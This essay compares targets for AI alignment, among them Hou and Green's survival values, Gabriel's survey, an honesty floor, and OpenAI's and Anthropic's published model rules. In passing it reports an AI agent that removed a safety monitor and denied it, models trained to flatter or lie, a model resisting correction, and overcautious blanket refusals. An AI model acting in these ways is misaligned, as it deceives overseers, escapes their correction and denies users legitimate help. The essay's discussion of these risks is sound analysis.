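| Pleasure | present, which is good | absent, which is not bad |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing, because it avoids pain and nobody is there to miss the pleasure. He concludes that it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out. It doesn't follow that anyone may kill people who already exist.

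Benatar's position is consistent. He values preventing suffering and accepts the end of humanity as a result. He also holds that the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to enjoy it, so he would reject the claim that nothing can be good once nobody is left to value it.

Benatar may still be wrong. By his reasoning, someone who had eighty happy years and one toothache would have been better off never existing, which is very hard to believe. His most likely mistake is treating pain and pleasure differently. If it is good that a person who never exists feels no pain, it seems equally bad that this person feels no pleasure. Van Niekerk (2022), in *Can human extinction be morally desirable?*, also disputes Benatar's conclusion and compares his position with that of Albert Camus. These disagreements are about how good human lives are and how to compare them with non-existence, so accusing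 Benatar of contradicting himself cannot settle them.

### Better reasons to preserve humanity

Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen asks why it matters so much that others outlive them. Some philosophers answer that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Others hold that humanity itself is worth conserving.

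Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, develops the idea of conservation, the best reply on Jonas's behalf. On this view, humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and the right response to such value is to sustain it. Fanciullo, explaining Frick's position, compares humanity with natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Someone who values a language in this way wants people to keep speaking it, but doesn't think it should have as many speakers as possible.

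This avoids the objection that human purposes include murder, since one can value a language even though people tell lies in it. But it supports a weaker duty than Jonas wanted. Preserving humanity, unlike preserving a painting, means creating people who will suffer. If life became torture for nearly everyone, the value of humanity might not justify continuing the species, but Jonas thought the duty to continue it would still hold. In *A good exit*, Handfield goes further and argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour ending it sooner.

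Hou and Green would do better to drop the claim of contradiction and point out how many other aims depend on human survival. A cancer researcher, a grandmother and a novelist who hopes to have readers in a century want different things, but all of them need people to go on existing. Like the need for freedom in Gewirth's argument, this need comes from people's aims, although a few aims don't involve it. This shared need makes human survival a sensible target for an AI system whose users agree about little else. But it gives Benatar, or someone who cares only about the present, no reason to value human survival.

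Nearly everyone values survival, but this is weak evidence that survival is good. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that discredits them. Selection would have favoured people who cared about staying alive and raising children whether or not these things were good. Dale and Saad also consider AI systems that become misaligned in response to such arguments. Developers who want a system to protect people therefore shouldn't make its commitment depend on whether it finds the reductio convincing.

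### From a value to a rule

Hou and Green expect developers to turn the five values into mid-level goals, standards and guidelines, and to use those in training. They give the example of making a model helpful, honest and harmless. Under their proposal, a helpful model promotes the five values, a harmless model does not threaten them, and honesty becomes the rule "Do not lie". They leave more specific rules to each organisation, because there are too many to list without knowing the context.

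They also list risks for developers to consider under each value. A system might assist followers of an apocalyptic cult, draw people away from their families, encourage rudeness, change how children learn their culture, or make up facts. The list works well as a checklist because a developer who had thought only about weapons might not have considered whether a chatbot was replacing its users' friends.

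A conflict between values is a harder test. Suppose a mayor has just seen a video proving that a police officer lied about a fatal shooting. A similar case led to riots last year. To keep the city calm over the weekend, the mayor asks an AI system to write a statement saying that investigators have found nothing new.

If the values are only conditions for humanity's continuation, they don't settle what the system should do, because humanity will survive either the lie or a riot. Hou and Green require only that people's understanding of reality be "true enough" for humanity to go on, and humanity has survived a great deal of official lying.

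Hou and Green also say that the values can serve as a basis for flourishing if developers interpret them more generously. On that reading, truth counts against writing the statement and social order counts in favour. They call the values a network in which each depends on the others, but they don't say how to weigh truth against order. Survival can't settle the conflict either, because people might die in a riot this weekend without the statement, and others might die later if it teaches police officers that the city will cover for them.

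The rule "Do not lie" gives a definite answer, but a developer could just as easily derive "Do not say anything likely to cause violence" from the value of society, and somebody has to decide which rule takes priority. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that honesty always counts in favour of an act but other values, such as kindness, can outweigh it. If so, a developer who accepts truth as a foundational value still has to decide when to make exceptions.

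The system should probably refuse to write the false statement and offer to help write a true one, such as that an independent prosecutor has new evidence. It could also help the mayor plan for a peaceful weekend. It should refuse because residents could reasonably reject a principle that let officials deceive them whenever the truth might make them angry. This is the kind of reason Scanlon gives, and it has little to do with the survival of the species.

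Training can widen the gap, as optimising for a benchmark can. If raters reward answers that seem to support social order, the model may learn to write soothing prose. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) compares this kind of failure to teaching to the test.

Even when human survival really is at stake, developers need more than the list of values, because they have to decide how much risk to accept. Jonas allowed that a statesman might risk a nation's existence in war to prevent a terrible evil, but he held that no improvement in people's lives could justify any risk to humanity's existence. Tiarsmith replies that nobody can be certain that the cautious course is safe either. For example, a model that refused every question with a conceivable link to a pandemic would also slow vaccine research. Developers therefore have to estimate both dangers and decide how to compare them.

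### Limits that Hou and Green accept

Hou and Green acknowledge that their theory is centred on human beings and treats other creatures as valuable only as means to human existence. It therefore permits keeping hens in constant pain if this doesn't endanger people. Hou and Green suggest extending the theory by giving each species its own foundational values, usually survival and reproduction, with society and education added where they apply. People would then have to settle conflicts between species in some other way.

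Under this extension, an AI system that counted as a species of its own would have its own survival as its first value. Hou and Green accept that an AI might have different values from ours, and say that this danger is why alignment matters. But their argument would give such a system no reason to care about human beings, so developers would have to make it care by some other means.

Hou and Green also admit that the number of values is open to debate. Combining the short-term and long-term versions would leave three, and Jonas used only one. They keep five because surviving today is very different from surviving for a thousand years, and they expect any further value to fit under one of the five. The values missing from the list matter more than its length. Freedom and fairness are hard to fit in, since humanity might last for a very long time under a competent tyranny.

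Hou and Green presented their paper as a poster at a 2023 workshop of NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and invited others to suggest alternative lists. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) also works from broad values to specific ones, but starts from psychological theories of what people value. Its broadest level has four headings: moral foundations, rights protection, sustainability and system governance. This list gives rights the prominence that Hou and Green's lacks, but has no heading for truth or education, so the shared approach evidently doesn't determine which broad values to start with.

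The last difficulty is that people will interpret the same value differently. Hou and Green allow this, as long as the interpretations are consistent enough worldwide for humanity to last. That condition excludes very little. One government may believe that society depends on a free press and another that it depends on censorship, and both countries could last for centuries. Hou and Green leave open whether any AI system can be aligned with people whose views conflict. A developer that sells the same model in both countries has to settle the question, because the model will either help a user criticise the government or refuse.

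## Needs or preferences as the target for AI

A developer could try to stay out of political disputes by building a model that does whatever its user wants. Hou and Green instead started from what people need, and the two approaches conflict whenever someone wants something that is bad for them. Gabriel's 2020 survey separated the technical question about AI values from the normative one and compared six possible alignment targets.

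| Target | The system does... | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| instructions | what the user tells it to do | it may be too literal, as Midas found when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold |
| expressed intentions | what the user means it to do | the user may be misinformed, or mean harm |
| revealed preferences | what the user's behaviour suggests they prefer | the user may be addicted, or have learned to expect very little |
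| informed preferences | what the user would want if rational and informed | the user might still want to hurt someone |
| interests or well-being | what is objectively best for the user | the user may have no right to it |
| values | what it morally ought to do, as a person or society sees it | people disagree about that |

Following intentions is a clear improvement on following instructions, but a system that works very fast may have to act before anyone has formed an intention. It could then rely on the choices it has seen people make, but many different sets of preferences would explain the same choices. Suppose a woman buys a cheese sandwich every day. She may love cheese, dislike making decisions, or have only £3 to spend. These explanations fit her past choices equally well, but they lead to different predictions if the canteen starts selling soup for £4. Past choices are also a poor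 guide to what people would prefer in an emergency, because most people have never been in one.

Even if an AI system correctly infers people's preferences, they might not be worth acting on. Some people want to control their neighbours' private lives. Others want very little because they have never had much, and a system that served their preferences would help to keep them deprived. Gabriel cites Sen's warning that people can become reconciled to deprivation.

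Informed preferences don't rest on factual mistakes, but Hume thought that a person could know every relevant fact and still have any aim at all. Some philosophers reply that certain aims are irrational, such as giving up one's health and friendships to spend one's life counting blades of grass. But they disagree about which aims a rational person must have, so Gabriel looks for a less disputed target.

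### Why Gabriel likes interests, and why he wants more

A system aligned with people's interests would promote things such as health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. Gabriel gives several reasons to find this attractive. Psychologists and economists can study what makes lives go well, and he thinks disagreement about the core of well-being is fairly narrow. The system would not help people harm themselves, and if it took account of everyone's interests, it would be less likely to harm others. He concludes that AI should not act against human interests, and treats this, along with safety, as a rough condition for accepting any system.

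He still finds the target incomplete, because an act can serve people's interests and still be wrong. Stealing may benefit the thief, and framing an innocent person to prevent a riot could serve the interests of a whole society. A theory of interests also needs an account of whose interests count, including whether those of animals and people not yet born do, and it may leave out the value of the natural world for its own sake.

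Gabriel objects that interests need to be accompanied by principles about how to treat people. A defender of interests can answer that theft harms the owner's well-being, so a system that aimed at everyone's good would refuse to help the thief. But framing an innocent person might save several lives, and the people saved have interests too. The defender could add that nobody may use a person in this way, whatever the benefits. That is probably right, but it is a principle of the kind Gabriel says is needed, and no fact about health or friendship establishes it.

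Gabriel therefore prefers to align AI with values, by which he means, in practice, people's beliefs about value. Values can combine the other targets. For example, Mill's harm principle lets people do as they like unless they would harm someone else, so a system based on it would follow a user's wishes within a limit set by other people's interests. Someone still has to choose the values, so Gabriel turned to fair processes.

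### The case against preferences

Getting what they prefer may not do people any good, as Gabriel's examples of addiction and deprivation illustrate. This is a more serious objection to preferences as a target for AI than their instability, which critics often raise first. A man planning his week on Sunday wants to go running on Thursday, but on Thursday he wants to stay in bed. Inferring his preferences from his behaviour does not make them consistent. Instability is a weak objection by itself because a system can ask him again, and people's needs change too.

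Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed guiding a powerful system by what humanity would want if people were better informed, thought faster and were closer to their own ideals. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. A further objection to using improved preferences like these is that someone has to decide which changes to people count as improvements. If that decision rests on further preferences, the same question arises about those, and if it rests on a standard of good judgement or good character, then that standard is the real target.

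The circularity is a bigger problem for character than for information. A woman about to eat a poisonous mushroom would want to know that it is poisonous, and we can say so without a theory of what is good for her. But we may need such a theory to say whether she would be better for becoming more ambitious, or more content with what she has. More facts might not settle that question, and her present wishes might be what needs correcting.

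Some critics would have AI aim at human flourishing instead of preferences. They think people can study flourishing much as they study health, using biology, psychology and history, and can be wrong about it. Some of them want a system to understand what is good for people and act accordingly, rather than pursue a fixed list of goods, because it could exploit gaps in the list.

This avoids making anyone's say-so the standard, but it leaves developers without an important safeguard, an agreed specification to check the system against. If a system produced the conclusion that people flourish best without private property, its developers could not easily tell whether this was a discovery or a malfunction. Psychologists could find out what happens to people without property, but they would still have to judge whether those people live better. They would probably ask the people concerned, so preferences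 would still be used as evidence.

### A floor under preferences

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) make the more definite proposal that developers should hold every model to a minimum standard that no user's or society's preferences can lower. The model's objective is competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem. Factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints on how it does so. Beyond this standard, models can adapt to local languages and manners, and to the many trade-offs on which people legitimately differ.

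Their main evidence is that users want accurate and honest AI, but raters tend to reward agreement more consistently than correction, so models trained on those ratings learn to agree with people. Raters also share common misconceptions. For example, people in high-income countries typically underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated, and a rater who believes the lower figure may mark down a correct answer.

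Kazeev and Phan would test accuracy against the world instead, using measures such as forecasting scores. One common score squares the gap between the probability a forecaster states and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that a treatment will work. A model that reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A model that reports 95% because patients like confidence might earn higher ratings, but its expected score is worse, at 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² ≈ 0.27.

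Judging a system by results creates a problem that Kazeev and Phan call the paternalism loophole. Suppose a course of exercises cures 40% of the patients who finish it. If the model tells patients this, half of them finish, and 20% of the whole group recover. If it tells them the exercises nearly always work, 90% finish and 36% recover. A system trained only on recoveries would learn to lie. Kazeev and Phan therefore rule out lying, however much good it would do. They still let the model choose what to emphasise and when to mention something, and compare this freedom to an honest doctor's.

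The same constraint lets a model write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. If a law requires the model to leave something out, it should disclose the omission where the law permits. If every way of helping breaks a constraint, it should refuse. A model that answered the door for the man with a refugee in his attic could stay silent, but it could not tell the killers that nobody was there. Silence might give the refugee away, so an absolute ban on lying still has the drawback it had for Finnis.

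Only one of Hou and Green's five values, truth, appears directly in the floor. Kazeev and Phan also let the user's goal determine what counts as competent help. They allow separate safety limits on lawful but harmful requests, but the floor does not specify those limits. Their justification for the floor also relies partly on preferences, since they describe it as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. They therefore have a good argument against training on ratings, but a much weaker one against treating informed preferences as the target.

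### The case for preferences

A system that acts on its own view of what people need is likely to be paternalistic, interfering with their choices for their own good. It will also often be mistaken, because people usually know more about their own lives than an assistant does. For example, Griffin's scholars, who preferred books to exercise equipment, were better placed than anyone else to weigh the two.

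Most lists of basic goods include autonomy, so a system that overrides people's choices damages one of the goods it is supposed to protect. It might do so even when its judgement is better than theirs. A daughter who chooses every meal, friend and book for her father may choose well, but he would still lose something that matters to him.

Gabriel may be right that people largely agree on what belongs in the core of well-being, but they agree much less about how to rank its parts. A monk, a soldier and a mother of six can all accept that health, knowledge and family are good and still want to live very differently. This disagreement is a further reason for caution, because a system needs a ranking whenever it has to choose between these goods.

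The most important consideration may be who decides what is good for people. A company that trains its views about flourishing into a popular model affects millions of users, far more than the few thousand patients a doctor with odd views would affect. In March 2026, OpenAI gave this as a reason not to have its models pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. It said that training them to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

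Choosing preferences as the target for AI is itself a moral decision. But a company that trains a model to follow users' choices within limits leaves far more questions for other people to decide than one that trains it to pursue a particular account of the good life.

### The painter's tablets

Consider a painter with heart disease who takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. It makes him too tired to paint, so he asks an AI assistant how to stop taking it. Stopping may shorten his life, and stopping suddenly is especially dangerous. No one depends on him.

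If the target is informed preference, the answer depends on why he wants to stop. If he understands the risk and would rather have two years of painting than ten without it, the assistant should help him. If he wants to stop because a friend told him the tablets are useless, he would probably change his mind once he knew better, so the assistant should correct the mistake first. The case is harder if he is severely depressed and wants to die. A person can be fully informed and still want to die, so a target based only on informed preferences may give the assistant no reason to hold back.

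An assistant that targets need has a reason to protect him when he is depressed, but the target works less well when he is thinking clearly. If the assistant ranked health above everything else, it would refuse to discuss the matter, as though his painting were a trivial desire. A broader list of needs would include his work and his autonomy, but then the needs conflict, and the list does not determine which should take priority.

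Refusing might not even protect his health. He could throw the tablets away that evening, which is the most dangerous thing he could do. An assistant whose only goal was his survival might still do best to explain the risks, warn him not to stop suddenly, and suggest asking his doctor about a lower dose or a different drug.

It seems best for an AI assistant to use a person's needs to decide what to make sure they know. If they are in danger, they need to hear about it whether or not they asked, but once they understand the danger, the decision is theirs. This works only for people who can make an informed choice. When an illness has badly impaired someone's judgement, their needs should count for much more, and for a newborn, needs are the only guide.

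### OpenAI's five values

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These differ from Hou and Green's five values, which are conditions for humanity's continued existence. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that, as models become more capable and take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values to respond well in situations that instructions don't explicitly address.

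OpenAI's foundational value is faithfulness, which it describes as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work they can rely on. In Gabriel's terms, the target is mostly intentions and informed preferences, with interests as a limit.

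The limits in OpenAI's *Model Spec* differ in strength. Only the Spec can set root-level rules, and neither developers nor users can override them. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context alone can override guidelines. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. Red lines on how anyone may use the models rank above all of these rules. The *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using the models to facilitate severe harms such as crimes against humanity or to undermine human autonomy. The 2026 revision left the red lines unchanged.

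OpenAI's revised Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns equally against a model that seeks only immediate approval and a paternalistic one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it later and help them think, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

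This is close to the best answer for the painter, and it shows how OpenAI uses informed preferences without the full theory behind them. The model gives the actual painter information and time to find out for himself what he wants, so it doesn't have to calculate what an ideally rational painter would want. That avoids much of the circularity, because nobody has to define an improved version of him.

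Another argument for OpenAI's approach is that it makes models easier to oversee. A model that pursued humanity's long-term good as its own aim might conclude that it had to resist correction to achieve it. A model that aims to be faithful to people has less reason to resist, and the Spec also requires models to support correction and shutdown. But a model that follows people's intent can be misused, as with Del Pinal and colleagues' obedient models, so a target based on intent relies heavily on its firm limits.

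Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, approves of much of the Spec but objects that many of the new examples have an obvious answer for several reasons at once, so a model can't learn from them what to do when the values conflict. The angry email is an easy case because a reminder barely inconveniences the user. He also objects that OpenAI removed or reduced passages about kindness and loving humanity as part of retiring "style guidance", since loving humanity is not a style. The painter's assistant will need something like kindness to notice that he sounds hopeless, although OpenAI could reply that care already covers this.

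### Claude's constitution

Anthropic has moved further from rules. Its 2023 constitution for Claude was a list of principles from sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to Fortune (2026). In January 2026 the company published a very different one, which explains its reasoning at length and mostly asks Claude to use judgement. Anthropic accepts that specific rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but argues that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw, and that broad principles are more useful there. It keeps a few "hard constraints" for cases where the stakes are very high. For example, Claude must never give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack.

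Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not rest on a single moral theory. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic hopes that Claude, like human beings, can be ethical without first resolving difficult philosophical questions. Anthropic is more interested in Claude's ethical practice than in its theorising. This approach resembles Aristotle's practical wisdom more than a list of needs, although both can lead to the same behaviour.

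Human survival, agency, welfare and truth all appear in the two documents, but the companies do not treat them alike.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | red lines against severe harms | hard constraints, including one against helping to kill or disempower most of humanity |
| Human agency | one of the five values, with a red line against undermining autonomy | something to weigh, with human oversight given special priority |
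| Welfare | mainly defaults, under care and harm minimisation | something to weigh against autonomy and other goods |
| Truth | one of the five values | very nearly a hard constraint |

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also covers a version of the painter's case. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. OpenAI reaches much the same result by making the user's own aims the foundation. Under Anthropic's approach, however, welfare could occasionally outweigh autonomy, which gives Claude more room to protect a depressed painter but also to be paternalistic.

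Both companies protect survival mainly by forbidding certain acts, which is a sensible way to use a requisite. A model that must not help build a bioweapon isn't thereby trying to maximise a survival score, so the rule gives it no reason to exploit loopholes such as preventing the births of people who would have unmet needs. The disadvantage is that prohibitions don't lead a model to help people meet their needs. That has to come from its helpfulness or its care.

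Anthropic and OpenAI justify these limits without arguing that survival is the source of all other values. Anthropic justifies its fixed rules by how much is at stake. It gives safety priority over Claude's other ethical judgements mainly because it worries that its efforts to give Claude good values will fail. That is a better reason than the argument from absurdity because it applies whichever moral theory is true. Even a developer with the correct theory would need protection in case it had taught the theory badly. OpenAI's reason for restraint is that people should be able to run their own lives. This also doesn't depend on a theory of basic goods, though it assumes that autonomy is valuable.

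The legal scholar Yuval Shany is less satisfied. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, he complains that the constitution gives little information about how Anthropic uses it in training, or about the sources of the more specific guidelines that Claude also follows. The constitution also avoids some hard conflicts, such as one between Claude's loyalty to Anthropic and its commitment to public trust. These omissions make it harder to judge the target by reading the document. For example, the published preference for autonomy will not help the painter if an unpublished guideline on medical advice requires Claude to refuse questions like his.

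### Whether general principles steer models

A written target is useful only if training makes models act on it. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Honesty was already part of the Spec when, according to Constantin, OpenAI said a week before the revision that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained chat models with feedback from another model, which judged answers by a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, although the principle did not mention power. However, more detailed principles gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

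The result suggests that large models have already learned a good deal about what people consider good for humanity, so a single sentence can draw on all of it. This helps developers who can't foresee every case, but it does not give them a theory of what is best. The models presumably based their interpretation of the phrase on human writing, in which survival, welfare and freedom all appear without an agreed ranking. The study also measured models' responses about power, which are weaker evidence than how a model behaves when it has power.

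Del Pinal and colleagues came closer to testing conduct when they replaced their ten detailed articles with phrases such as "Be virtuous". The detailed articles did not make the model reliably safer than the short phrases did, but this may be because several of the articles encouraged independence.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of teaching a model *why* a principle matters, though such teaching is now central to both companies' hopes. OpenAI says it is testing new training methods to teach its values. A fair test would be to train two models on the same correct answers, give only one of them the reasons, and then compare them on cases where the usual answer no longer serves its purpose.

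Suppose both models have learned to tell people to see their doctor before changing a medicine, and the painter is snowed in for two weeks with five tablets left. A model that had learned only the rule might tell him to make an appointment. If the other had also learned that sudden changes are dangerous, it would help him phone a doctor or pharmacist today, while he still has tablets. A better answer from the second model would be evidence that reasons help models to generalise, but not that the reasons are sound, since a model could also generalise consistently from a bad argument.
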